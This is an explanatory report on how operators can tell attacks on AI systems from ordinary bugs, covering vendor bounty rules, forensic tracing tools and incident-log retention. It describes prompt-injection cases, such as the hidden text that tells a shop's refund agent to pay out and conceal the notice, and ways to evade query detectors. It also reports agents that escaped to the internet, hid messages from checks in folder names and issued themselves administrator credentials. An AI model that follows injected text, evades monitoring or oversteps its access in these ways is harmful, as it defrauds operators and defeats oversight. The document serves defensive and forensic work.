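Companies that sell AI systems also direct many reports away from their security teams, under published rules. Most of these rules belong to bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. They cover reports that an attack is possible, whereas an operator may face an attack already under way. But the rules show how vendors distinguish a security flaw from a model's ordinary behaviour. Microsoft's security response centre uses its own scale to sort incoming reports.

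The distinction matters most for prompt injection and for jailbreaks, in which users word requests to make a model break its own rules. The table compares three large vendors. The Google entries are based on SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, and the OpenAI entries on the company's announcement of its safety bounty (OpenAI, 2026).

| Vendor | Accepted for a security or safety bounty | Handled elsewhere or excluded |
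| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft (rules as of late 2024) | Prompt injection that steals another user's data or performs privileged actions on their behalf | Prompt injection or altered inputs that only change the output, which Microsoft calls a "content-related issue" |
| Google (October 2025) | Attacks that change a victim's account or data, or leak sensitive information without approval | Prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues as such, which users should report through feedback tools in the product |
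| OpenAI (March 2026) | Text from a third party that hijacks a user's agent and causes harm or leaks data, if it works at least half the time | Jailbreaks, apart from occasional private programmes on particular dangers |

All three sort reports by consequence more than by technique. Fortune (2025) described how the security company Aim had found a way to attack Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, with a single email. Copilot read hidden instructions in the email, collected sensitive data from internal files and concealed where the instructions had come from. Such prompt injection clearly meets Microsoft's criteria. In August 2026, Microsoft also patched a flaw in Copilot that let attackers extract users' data through a specially written web link, according to the OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026).

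Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, show how far other vendors share this approach. They examined 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Only 48 vendors, or 18%, mentioned AI issues in their policies at all. The policies that named a type of problem usually said whether the vendor would accept it:

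| Type of report | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (made-up information) | 1 | 6 |

Most vendors do not say whether they treat prompt injection or jailbreaks as security problems, and vendors are much more likely to exclude jailbreaks than prompt injection. It is therefore an exaggeration to say that they refuse to treat prompt injection as a security problem. If a company's engineers suspect an attack on a model it bought, they may have no way to report it to the vendor.

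Piao and colleagues found that vendors' most common reasons for these exclusions were that a report showed too little security impact, that the model was behaving as expected, and that the vendor couldn't reproduce the problem consistently. Google added that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible. When OpenAI opened its first bounty programme in 2023, TechTarget reported that the company considered model safety issues a poor fit because they "are not individual, discrete bugs". A programmer can close a hole in a website with a few lines of code, but changing how a model responds may require training it further.

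Google also has a practical reason to prefer its feedback tools. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) explain in *How we’re securing the AI frontier* that these tools record the model version and the user's context, which the safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour. This is a good argument for sending reports to model specialists first, since a security analyst could do little with only a screenshot of a strange answer.

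The argument about the user's own session is convincing for most jailbreaks, because the person who tricks the model is also the one who sees the result. It fails when the instructions come from a third party, since the user is then the victim. OpenAI's rules make this distinction explicitly. Microsoft's rules depend on whether the attacker obtains data or privileges. If a Microsoft product gave out the fraudster's phone number, the injection would apparently count as a content-related issue, although a customer could lose money. Google's older *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, in a version from March 2025, were broader and covered injections into tools whose responses decide matters that directly affect users.

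Some researchers object that vendors dismiss real weaknesses. The engineer John Russell reported four problems in Copilot, including a prompt injection that exposed its system prompt, the hidden instructions a developer gives a model. Microsoft closed the cases because they "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities", according to HackingPassion, a hacking blog. TecnetOne, a security vendor, says the dispute that followed was over whether these were actual threats or known limitations of language models. Microsoft was following its published rules in at least one respect, since they put the extraction of system prompts out of scope. This makes the refusal look less arbitrary, though it doesn't show that the rules are right.

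Piao and colleagues object more broadly that vendors' policies often exclude harmful content, which was the issue in most of the 320 incidents they examined involving the vendors that mentioned AI. They also note that when Boucher and colleagues told several companies about an attack using invisible characters, they received little response, and most of the companies did not fix the problem at the time. However, many harmful-content incidents involve no attacker, so a security team would not necessarily handle them better.

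Requiring a problem to be reproducible can also exclude real attacks, because an attacker needs to succeed only once. Suppose an injected email hijacks an agent in 20% of attempts, well below OpenAI's bounty threshold of 50%. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends ten such emails has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. The threshold makes sense for a bounty, since staff must be able to confirm a report before they pay for it, but it would be a poor test of whether an attack had occurred.

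The same is true of proof of harm. Aim's researchers spent about three months studying how Copilot worked before they could demonstrate data theft. The travel company's customer has only a wrong phone number, and the support agent has only the customer's word for it. If the company sorted complaints by a vendor's criteria, it would demand evidence of serious consequences before anyone had looked for them. OpenAI can more easily correct mistakes in the first sorting, because its safety and security teams can pass reports to each other as they learn more.

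## What evidence separates an attack from a bug?

Evidence suggests an attack if it appears more often when there is an attacker than when there isn't. Most of this evidence comes from comparing failures with cases in which the system worked, and engineers can make many of these comparisons without suspecting an attack. Vendors sort reports mainly by how much harm they show and whether staff can reproduce the failure, but neither is good evidence of whether someone caused it on purpose.

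### Questions that help to tell them apart

A defect in a new release should affect every request that uses the changed code, starting when the release goes live. An attack that arrives through an email, a web page or a data supplier should affect only the requests that use that source, whichever version of the software is running. An engineer can therefore check first whether the failures began with a release, and then whether they share a source. Timing alone is weak evidence, because a company that releases software daily will have released something shortly before almost any failure.

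Operators can replay saved requests on the old and new versions of the software to tell whether a failure comes from the release or from the inputs. If the new version fails on both old and new requests while the old version handles both correctly, the release is the likely cause. If both versions fail on the new requests only, something in the inputs has changed. The inputs include everything the model read, such as the user's message, retrieved documents and tool results. If the old version now fails on old requests that it used to handle correctly, the cause is probably something that both versions share, such as a library, a model file or a faulty server.

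Operators can also look for a feature that the failed inputs share. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2021) mentions a backdoor that makes a model read a stop sign as a speed limit whenever the sign has a yellow sticker. Ordinary errors can share a feature too, as when a model misreads signs in fog, but fog makes any sign harder to read. A small sticker leaves the sign legible, and it is even harder to explain why it would always produce the same wrong answer. A model can still learn such a link by accident if most of the stickered signs in its training data happened to be speed limits.

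An attack is more likely if someone gains from the failure, but people also take advantage of bugs they didn't cause. For example, thousands of people may buy tickets when a pricing error makes flights almost free. Signs that someone prepared to profit before the failure began are much stronger evidence of an attack, because an opportunist could not have known the failure was coming.

Signs that someone is working around a repair point to an attack rather than a bug. If an engineer blocks a web page that contains an injected instruction and the same instruction appears on another page the next day in different words, an attacker is by far the best explanation. A change in symptoms alone is weaker evidence, because a bug can also behave differently while engineers investigate it, as one of Claude's bugs did in 2025.

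Finally, an engineer can compare the system with its official history. Access records show who changed a file, and provenance records show where a dataset or document came from. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, so a different hash means the file has changed. A matching hash shows only that the file is identical to the one it was compared with. The infected LiteLLM package, for example, would have matched the copy in the official repository. Only comparing it with source code that the maintainers had reviewed could have exposed it.

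### What each kind of attack leaves behind

The table gives a typical signature for each kind of attack, with an innocent cause that can produce much the same evidence.

| Attack | Typical signature | Innocent imitation | Useful check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evasion | A wrong answer after a series of nearly identical queries | An app keeps resending a blurred photograph | Do the queries change in small steps towards the wrong answer? |
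| Poisoning | After retraining, inputs that share an irrelevant feature all get the same wrong answer | A supplier mislabelled a batch of data | Which training examples are responsible, and who supplied them? |
| Prompt injection | The agent departs from its task after reading a particular text | A policy document is out of date | Does the behaviour stop without the text, and who wrote it? |
| Supply-chain compromise | After an update, a component opens files or connections it doesn't need | The new version has added usage statistics | Do the installed files match the reviewed source code? |
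| Training sabotage | The code that ran differs from the official copy | An engineer forgot to save a local change | Does the official code work on another machine? |

The wording of a text can be strong evidence of prompt injection. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes a defence for AI agents in which a second model reviews risky actions. This model is instructed to look for text that is not ordinary content of its type but "is addressed to the AI agent and issues instructions". A hotel review is normally written for other travellers, so one that tells an AI assistant which phone number to give out is suspicious. The second model also checks texts that the agent did not name as a source, because agents sometimes follow an instruction they have read and attribute the result to the user's request.

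A single evasion looks like an ordinary model error, but the attacker usually has to try many versions of the input first. In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) tested how easily a defender could notice this probing. They ran two attacks on an image classifier, with 100 trials each. An attacker who could see only the model's outputs needed between 63 and 72 queries on average, and successive queries were very similar.

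A detector called Blacklight compared each query with the previous 50. On a model trained to resist evasion, it caught 87 of these 100 attacks, after 22 queries on average, and 93 of 100 attacks by someone who knew the model's internal workings. On an ordinary model, it caught only 76 and 59 respectively, because that model was easier to fool and some attackers succeeded before sending enough queries to be detected.

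Blacklight raised no false alarms on about 132,000 ordinary images and voice commands, but these came from research collections. A security camera that sends almost the same picture every second might well trigger it. An attacker can also hide the probes among ordinary queries. When Eykholt and colleagues spaced the probes widely enough to outlast the detector's memory, nearly all the attacks succeeded. Attackers can also avoid detection by training a copy of the model on its answers to ordinary queries and practising on the copy. Some attackers hardly need to probe at all. Eykholt and colleagues cite a study of phishing websites in which real attackers used simple tricks such as blurring, cropping and misspelling. A burst of similar queries is therefore good evidence of an evasion attack, but not seeing one is only weak evidence that no attack took place.

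### An example: the refunds that began with a release

Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to answer customers and pay refunds. The shop refunds faulty goods only after the customer has returned them. At 10:00 on a Tuesday, it releases a new version of the agent, with revised instructions to settle complaints in one conversation if possible. By evening, the agent has paid 40 refunds for headphones that nobody has returned. It normally makes one or two such mistakes a week.

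The release is the most obvious explanation. The first improper refund came at 10:40, and an agent told to settle complaints quickly might well skip the return. The engineer on call restores Monday's version, and the improper refunds stop. Many engineers would then close the ticket.

But the release had also rebuilt the index the agent uses to find help pages, and going back to Monday's version restored both the old index and the old instructions. To find out which change mattered, the engineer replays the 40 conversations in an isolated copy of the system, using each combination of software and index. The table shows how many replays ended in an improper refund.

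| | Monday's index | Tuesday's index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monday's software | 0 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Tuesday's software | 1 of 40 | 38 of 40 |

The improper refunds depend on the index, and the new instructions make little or no difference. The engineer then checks which pages the agent read. Of the 600 refund requests the agent handled on Tuesday, it retrieved a troubleshooting page for one brand of headphones in 43, including all 40 that led to improper refunds. When the engineer removes this page from Tuesday's index and replays the 40 conversations again, the agent asks for the headphones back in 39.

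The page evidently caused the refunds, but this doesn't show that anyone intended it to. *TRACE* (2026) includes an artificial test case with a similar but innocent cause. An agent sends a $45,000 invoice to the wrong department because an outdated policy file gives a limit of $50,000 instead of the current $25,000. Replaying the requests without that file would also make the error disappear.

The engineer therefore reads the page's source and finds a paragraph in white letters on a white background. It tells AI assistants that the manufacturer no longer requires returns, and that they should pay immediately and not mention the notice. The hidden text suggests an attack. A manufacturer might waive returns during a recall, and an employee might clumsily address the notice to the agent, but that employee would have no reason to hide it from customers.

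The records remove most of the remaining doubt. Someone added the paragraph on Friday through the account of an outside seller who is allowed to edit the page, and the shop has no record of a recall. Of the 40 refunds, 29 went to customers who opened their accounts between Friday and Tuesday morning, before the agent had paid any improper refund, so they could not have heard about the weakness from other customers.

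Friday's edit had no effect until Tuesday because the agent was still using the old index. The release exposed the shop to the attack but did not cause it. If the engineer had closed the ticket after rolling back to Monday's version, the refunds would have started again the next time someone rebuilt the index, and the engineer might have blamed that release as well.

### Combining clues that overlap

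The edit history and a changed hash would both reflect Friday's edit, so they are not independent clues. A Bayesian network accounts for such overlaps. It is a diagram that links possible causes to the evidence they would produce, with probabilities for each link. In a network for the refunds, "attack" and "innocent mistake" would both lead to "edited page", which would lead to the changed hash and the entry in the edit history. Once the engineer had seen the entry, the hash would barely change the estimated probability of an attack.

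*Bayesian network model to distinguish between intentional attacks and accidental technical failures* (Chockalingam et al., 2021) describes a Bayesian network for floodgates, which are run by industrial control systems rather than AI. An operator who sees incorrect sensor readings needs to know whether the sensor has failed or someone has tampered with the readings, because a new sensor would not keep an attacker out. The network combines what the operator observes with conditions that make an attack or a failure more likely. Safety and security experts helped build it and validated its structure, but that validation does not show how accurate its probabilities are. The probabilities in a network for AI systems would also be uncertain, because there are few real cases from which to estimate how often each clue appears in attacks and in faults.

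### Tracing an error to poisoned data

Researchers have automated some of this detective work. The tool built by Shan and colleagues starts with one input that a model has misclassified and looks for the training examples responsible. Poisoning usually works only when many examples act together, so the tool tests groups of examples:

1. It estimates how each training example has influenced the model's parameters.
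2. It divides the examples into two groups with different kinds of influence.
3. It makes the model approximately "unlearn" one group, by training it to consider every answer equally likely for those examples while preserving what it learned from the rest.
4. If the model is now at least as confident in the original wrong answer, the tool discards the group as innocent. It then divides the remaining examples and repeats the process until it can discard no more.

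The condition for discarding a group is:

loss after unlearning the group ≤ loss before

The loss on the wrong answer is low when the model assigns that answer a high probability. In one test, the loss was 0.09 at the start. It fell to 0.02 when the model unlearned a clean group of training data, and rose to 6.91 when the model unlearned the poisoned group, because the poisoned data had caused the mistake.

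Shan and colleagues tested the tool on six kinds of poisoning, using image and malware classifiers. In each of these tests, at least 98.4% of the examples it identified were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of the poisoned examples. Searches took from two minutes to three and a half hours. Disguising the poison as ordinary data mostly weakened the attack. In one set of tests, the disguise reduced the attack's success rate from 99.5% to 28.3%, while 95.9% of the examples the tool identified were still poisoned.

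The tool can also help an operator who doesn't yet know whether poisoning took place. An evasion attack or an ordinary error depends on fine details of the model, so unlearning any large group of training examples should disrupt it. If the tool can't discard either group in the first round, it reports that the cause was not poisoning. Shan and colleagues tested this on 2,000 evasion attacks and 500 ordinary errors, and the tool never wrongly reported poisoning. But it doesn't distinguish evasion from ordinary error, so an operator who gets this result still has to find out whether there was an attack.

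A positive result doesn't prove intent either. If a supplier carelessly gave thousands of images the same wrong label, the tool would presumably identify them just as it identifies poison. Shan and colleagues warn that an attacker could design a failure so that the tool implicates an innocent supplier, and they recommend that a person confirm the result before anyone acts on it. The method requires the complete training data and assumes at most half of it is poisoned. The tests did not include language models.

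*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to models that many participants train together without sharing their data. Its method identifies the malicious participants.

### Tracing an output to injected text

The cause of a language model's unexpected output may be in the text it has just processed. The simplest test is to remove one passage at a time and see whether the output changes, but this can fail if two passages each produce the same output. If a web page gives a false release date and an attacker has injected an instruction to give the same date, removing either one changes nothing. Testing each passage alone avoids this problem but misses instructions that an attacker has split between two passages.

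Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, measure how much groups of passages contribute to the output, alone and in combination. Their method keeps the groups that contribute most, splits each in half and measures again, until only single passages remain. They tested it on documents of roughly 10,000 to 18,000 words that contained injected instructions. Of the passages it picked out, 94% to 98% contained injected text, and it found 77% to 84% of all such passages. In a test with three injected instructions per document, removing the five highest-ranked passages reduced the attack's success rate from 77–96% to 3% or less. One search took six to eleven minutes on a powerful server, which is too slow for every answer but fast enough for investigating an incident.

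Asking a model which passages support the output is much quicker, but an attacker can interfere with its reply. Wang and colleagues planted false statements in a database and had GPT-4o, a model from 2024, identify the passages behind the wrong answers. In one dataset, 88% of the passages it named were planted. When the planted passages also contained the sentence "Do not cite this passage", the figure fell to 50%.

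Like the poisoning tool, this method finds a cause without showing whether anyone intended the result. Wang and colleagues also use it on an innocent failure, in which Google's AI search suggested putting glue in pizza sauce because of a joke on Reddit. *AttnTrace* (2025), a later method for the same task, traces an AI system's favourable review to an injected instruction that demanded one, and the text of that instruction makes the intent fairly clear.

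*PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) finds injected text without access to the model that followed it. It first splits a document wherever the meaning shifts abruptly from one word to the next. A detector then finds the segments that contain instructions, and a final step looks for nearby text that doesn't fit the rest of the document. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for agents, removing the text it found reduced the attack's success rate from 65% to zero in banking tasks and from 92% to 5% in tasks using the messaging service Slack. The method took about 11 seconds per document on a modest processor.

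*PromptLocate* has a serious limitation for an operator who believes a failure is a bug, because it runs only after someone or something has flagged a document as contaminated. Jia and colleagues point out that an attacker who evades the initial detector also evades the search.

*AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to automating the distinction between attacks and faults. The tool starts with a suspicious action, such as a deleted file, and finds the user request that preceded it. It then uses the agent's written reasoning to work out which information led to each action. It marks the actions that go beyond what the user authorised and traces them to their origin. If that origin is outside material, such as a web page, the tool reports a prompt injection. Otherwise, it does not report an attack, because the agent may have misunderstood something or made an execution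 error.

In tests on records of 600 successful attacks mixed with 1,800 ordinary requests, the tool recognised 97% of the attacks as prompt injections. For 94% of the attacks, it found exactly where the injected text had entered. On a sample of 100 attacks, it found the entry point in 94, while the general-purpose agents Codex and OpenClaw found it in 70 and 69 when they read the same records. The tool depends on the agent's written reasoning, which some commercial agents don't reveal.

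Yao and colleagues also tested the tool on harmless behaviour. It wrongly marked 13 of 369 legitimate steps (3.5%) as unauthorised. It also marked 25 steps in which the agent had gone beyond its task without any attack. But they did not test the whole procedure on failures with innocent causes, which operators most need to know about. Under the tool's rule, an outdated web page that led an agent to do something unauthorised could count as a prompt injection. The tool could also miss the refund attack. The customers had asked for refunds, so it would flag a problem only if the shop's returns rule was among the limits it checked.

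### How well automated tools diagnose failed agents

Most research on diagnosing agents tries to find the step where a run went wrong, without considering attackers. Finding that step would still help an operator, since the decisive step in the refund case was the retrieval of one page. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first large test of this kind. Its dataset, Who&When, contains records of failures from 127 multi-agent systems, in which people have marked the responsible agent and the decisive error. The best method found the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases but the exact step in only 14.2%, and some methods did worse than random guessing.

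Results from October 2026 on the same dataset are somewhat better. In *DeFA* (2026), a basic method that has a model check the record one step at a time found the exact step in 22% to 27% of cases, depending on the model. In about 60% of cases, its answer was within three steps of the correct one. An engineer could use that answer to decide where to start reading but could not rely on it for a diagnosis. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that every model tested had trouble finding the step and that larger models were not consistently better.

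Researchers have also tried training special models for the task and comparing failed runs with successful ones. *RecordRoute* (2026) lists these among many methods, many of which use a newer dataset, Who&When Pro, described in *ReCast* (2026). Its creators inserted one error into each of a set of successful runs and kept the 12,326 runs that then failed, so they know exactly which step caused each failure. The people who labelled the earlier dataset had to judge this afterwards.

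However, inserted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found superficial cues in Who&When Pro that can help a model guess the answer. In another dataset that mixes inserted and natural errors, a simple program that read one turn at a time did as well as GPT-4.1. It was better at finding the inserted errors and worse at finding the natural ones. High scores on such data may therefore be weak evidence of performance on real incidents.

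Even a perfect score would not show whether someone caused an error deliberately, because the 18 error types in Who&When Pro describe only what the agent did wrong. They cover perception, reasoning, planning, action, verification and coordination. Some failures also have causes outside the agent. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) excluded 12 of 100 failed runs from its test because the agent's behaviour had not caused them.

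### When the evidence misleads

All these methods can fail if data is missing. If the shop had kept only the customers' messages and the agent's replies, the engineer could not have found out which page the agent had read. The replays would also have looked normal if the attacker had since removed the paragraph.

Random variation can make an attack look like a passing error even when the records are complete. Suppose an instruction injected into a web page works in 20% of attempts. An engineer who replays the request five times has a 33% chance of seeing no failure, and might conclude that the page is harmless. With 20 replays, the chance is only about 1%. Random variation can also make two versions look different when they aren't. If the new version fails once in five replays and the old one never does, that is very weak evidence against the new version.

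An attack is hardest to distinguish from a bug when the attacker imitates one. Attackers can time an attack to coincide with a release, make it fail often enough to look random, or stop while engineers are investigating. They can't easily remove every clue, because the attack still has to achieve its purpose. For example, a fraudster who wants refunds must eventually have them paid to an account. An attacker who only wants to make a model slightly less reliable needs no such account and would be much harder to detect.

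Attackers can also target the investigation. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) describes experiments in which AI models examined a copy of a suspect's disk. Plain text planted on the disk led a model to write a false integrity error to the examiner's workstation. An examiner who saw only that error would have had good reason to look for a damaged disk. In another experiment, planted text made a model send a request over the internet that could have warned the suspect, even though the model had noticed the text and considered what it was. The experiments were small and used models that ran on local computers, so they don't show how often such an attack would succeed against the best current systems.

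## How does the wrong label damage the incident trail and delay detection?

Once operators label an attack a bug, the assigned engineer tries to get the system working again, and most ways of doing that change or delete something an investigator would need. These repairs can damage any part of the incident trail, meaning the logs, inputs, outputs, model versions, tickets and decisions from which someone could later reconstruct the failure. A repair may also relieve the symptom for a while, so nobody has a reason to look further.

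### What a bug ticket makes people do

| Response | What it can destroy | How the attacker can keep going |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restart the system | Anything held only in memory, such as running processes or an agent's unsaved session | A stolen password still works after the restart |
| Roll back to an older version | The state in which the failure occurred | The attacker's text is still at its source and returns with the next update |
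| Retrain the model | The model that gave the wrong answers, if the team overwrites it | The account that supplied the poisoned data can supply more |
| Clean the data | The poisoned examples, with their dates and origins | The attacker can submit different examples |
| Close the ticket | The reason to keep the logs beyond their normal deletion date | Nobody is watching for the next failure |

All five are sensible responses to a bug, and a team may need some of them during an attack too. Engineers lose the evidence because they make the repair before copying it.

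A repair may work only briefly, as when OpenAI rebuilt its package service in July 2026. The responders already knew they had a security incident, but they chose a repair that engineers also use for bugs. The new copy came online early on 6 July. According to OpenAI, the rebuild also cleared the message board the agents had been using to share their discoveries.

Testing resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet again through the rebuilt service, and that afternoon they started a new message board. They had kept the old board's messages in files, but they wrote the new ones into folder names, according to OpenAI's technical report. Anyone checking for the old kind of message would have found nothing.

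Repairs also fail to keep out an intruder who has stolen a way to get back in. On 13 July, agents obtained the key that the package service used to sign administrators' credentials. Six days later, agents running on a different model found that key material in the service's cache, where earlier agents had left it, and issued themselves a new administrator credential. They didn't need a malicious program running on the service, so an engineer who looked for one could have found nothing.

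Failures with a common cause often end up in separate tickets. One altered document might lead a customer to complain about a wrong answer, make an agent call the wrong tool and cause a spike in refunds. The support, engineering and finance teams would each see a minor problem with an ordinary explanation. Someone would have to read all three tickets together to notice that they involve the same document.

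### A delay of 39 days

Suppose an attacker steals the password of an employee who can edit the documents that a company's support assistant reads. On day 1, the attacker inserts a link to a fraudulent payment page, and the assistant starts giving it to customers. Each repair takes three days. Ten days after each repair, the attacker notices that the payments have stopped and edits another document.

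| Days | What happens | Cause on the ticket |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1–3 | The search team restores an older copy of the documents | Faulty update |
| 4–13 | No complaints | Closed |
| 14–16 | The data team deletes a document that contains the wrong link | Bad data |
| 17–26 | No complaints | Closed |
| 27–29 | The model team retrains the assistant and refreshes its documents | Model error |
| 30–39 | No complaints until the link reappears at the end of day 39 | Closed, then reopened |

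On day 39, an engineer finally reads the three old tickets together and suspects an attack. The delay is the number of repairs multiplied by the length of each cycle:

3 × (3 + 10) = 39 days

If the company deletes its logs after 30 days, the oldest ones now date from day 10. The logs from the first nine days are gone, including the records of the login with the stolen password and the first edit. Investigators can still find the later edits, but they may mistake the second one for the start of the attack. If they then restore the documents from a backup made on day 12, they could bring back something else that the attacker planted on day 1.

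The engineers spent only nine of the 39 days on repairs, so working faster would help little. If they halved the time for each repair, they would still take 34.5 days to suspect an attack. If each repair suppressed the symptom for 20 days instead of ten, the delay would grow to 69 days. If they compared the tickets one failure earlier, on day 26, they would suspect an attack 13 days sooner, and the logs would still include the attacker's first login.

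The numbers are invented, but real delays can be longer. At OpenAI, 69 days passed between the first post on the agents' message board, on 12 May, and the discovery on 20 July that agents had broken into Hugging Face. If the company had kept logs for only 30 days, it would have lost the record of 26 May, when the agents first succeeded in using the package service to reach the internet. Its published timeline goes back to 20 April, so it must have kept some records for longer.

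### What an incident trail must hold

An incident trail is useful if it lets an investigator test for both an attack and a fault. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) make the most detailed proposal for AI agents in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*. They adapt methods from fields such as aviation, where investigators trace an accident through a chain of causes. They list both hostile causes, such as prompt injection and poisoned training data, and innocent ones, such as an outdated software library or an unclear request. They then ask what information an investigator would need to test each cause.

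| What to keep | What it can help to establish |
| --- | --- |
| Full inputs, including the system prompt and retrieved text | Whether the agent read an instruction that its user never gave |
| The model's written reasoning and its outputs | Where the agent departed from its task |
| Tool calls, results and error messages | Whether a broken tool could explain the failure |
| Model, prompt and tool versions, with settings such as temperature | Whether engineers can reproduce the failure |
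| Change logs and data lineage (where data came from and who altered it) | Whether the failure began with a release or with a particular source |
| Access records | Who could have made the change, and from which account |

Ezell and colleagues recommend logging each component of an agent separately. Besides the model, an agent may have filters that block dangerous text, code that passes requests to tools, and a second model that checks the first. If a company logs only the final answer, an investigator can't tell whether a filter missed an injected instruction or never received it. They also recommend recording the state of tools before and after the agent uses them, such as the contents of a shopping cart. Their list concentrates on the agent itself, but the online shop's refund case also depended on knowing who had edited a help page, which the agent's own logs would not contain.

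Ezell and colleagues apply their framework to the Copilot attack that Aim demonstrated, in which a single email could make the assistant reveal confidential data. From public information, they could not determine whether Copilot failed to identify the hidden text as foreign or identified it and followed its instructions anyway. These two failures might need different fixes. To tell them apart, an investigator would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and the history of Microsoft's defences.

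A model's reasoning is useful to investigators but can mislead them, as Anthropic found when it investigated incidents from its own security tests. Nobody had attacked the Claude models involved, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet, and they broke into real outside systems. In July 2026, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures, largely because Claude repeatedly described the internet as a simulation in its reasoning. Anthropic later concluded that this reasoning was biased towards whatever let the model continue, and that it should not have relied on it so heavily.

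Anthropic changed its diagnosis partly because of tests in which it reran the models from chosen points in the original records, with altered evidence. One model, Mythos 5, still took harmful actions when the researchers strengthened the evidence that the environment was real, and stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous. Such a test requires the same model and the full record up to the chosen point. A company that had kept only a summary of the incident would have been left with the first diagnosis.

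### Privacy and storage costs

Text records are cheap to store. Suppose an assistant handles 100,000 requests a day and a full record of each takes up 200 kilobytes, for a total of 20 gigabytes a day. At two cents per gigabyte per month, the company would pay $12 a month to keep 30 days of records and $36 to keep 90. If the assistant uses a web browser and the company saves 25 megabytes of screenshots per request, keeping 90 days of screenshots would cost about $4,500 a month.

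Privacy is the more serious objection. Full records may contain medical questions, contracts and passwords, and someone who breaks into the log store could read 90 days of them instead of 30. Ezell and colleagues therefore suggest keeping complete logs for an initial period, and for longer if an investigation becomes necessary. They cite Anthropic, which as of 2025 kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI had also agreed with some approved customers to store nothing by default.

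Extending storage only when someone suspects an attack doesn't help if everyone thinks the failure is a bug. In the 39-day example, nobody would have asked for an extension until the records from the first nine days were gone. Ezell and colleagues also propose longer storage wherever incidents are more likely or could be more severe, for example when an agent can make purchases, even if nobody has reported a problem. This rule is better for misattributed attacks because it doesn't depend on the diagnosis.

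A company can also keep some records longer than others, for example by deleting customers' conversations after 30 days but keeping logins, edit histories, version numbers and file hashes for a year. In the example, that would have preserved the attacker's first login and edit while keeping little extra personal data about customers. The company should store these records where the AI system can't alter them. Axios reports that OpenAI's agents could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool.

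### Gaps in real records

Even a company that keeps its logs may find them incomplete. In *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, Zack Korman of the security-training company Pistachio describes testing Microsoft 365 Copilot on 4 July 2025 and noticing files missing from its audit log. The log normally records which file Copilot opens to answer an employee's question, but if the employee asked for a summary without a link to the file, the log did not show that Copilot had read it. Korman hadn't been looking for a security flaw, so he concluded that ordinary users could trigger the gap by accident.

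Copilot apparently recorded that a conversation had taken place but not which file it had read. heise online's *AI assistant* describes an empty log entry, and Redmond (2025), in *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records*, writes of missing file data, so the gap was probably narrower than Pistachio suggests by calling the log "empty". The heise headline, which says that Copilot falsified the logs, goes too far because leaving out a file is different from recording a false one.

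Microsoft classified the flaw as important and scheduled the full fix for 17 August. Korman says the company told him it had no plans to inform customers. He also says another researcher, Michael Bargury, had reported the same problem a year earlier. Pistachio sells security products and benefits from publicity about such flaws, but Redmond separately confirms the missing data and the fix. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025) notes no specific harm, but a company investigating a leaked contract that July could have searched the log, found no sign that Copilot had read the file, and wrongly ruled Copilot out.

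A second gap affected the record of changes to agents. *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (Knowles, 2026) reports that Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, failed to log some administrative actions from at least 29 August to 25 September 2025, including actions related to an agent's sharing, authentication and logging. If an intruder had changed one of these settings during that period, an engineer could have checked the log and concluded that nobody had changed the agent.

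The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting that stopped Anthropic's safety filters from blocking exchanges on platforms where contractors rate its models. The setting also had the unintended effect of switching off the logging of suspicious exchanges. Until April 2026, a reviewer could have found those exchanges only by going back to the raw transcripts, which covered around 133 million exchanges produced by about 50,000 people.

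Having the records doesn't guarantee that anyone can analyse them quickly. When Hugging Face investigated the intrusion by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, it had more than 17,000 recorded events. It first gave them to commercial AI models, which Fortune (2026) identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The providers' safety filters blocked many of the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers, and finished in hours what would usually take days.

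Hugging Face already knew it was dealing with an attack, and it doesn't say how much time it lost to the refusals. The filters had a legitimate purpose, since someone planning an attack might submit the same commands. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to its models without the restrictive filters. Hugging Face advises other companies to have a capable model ready on their own machines, which also keeps stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. A refusal could be a useful clue for an engineer who thinks the problem is a bug, because ordinary crash logs seldom contain anything that a safety filter would block.

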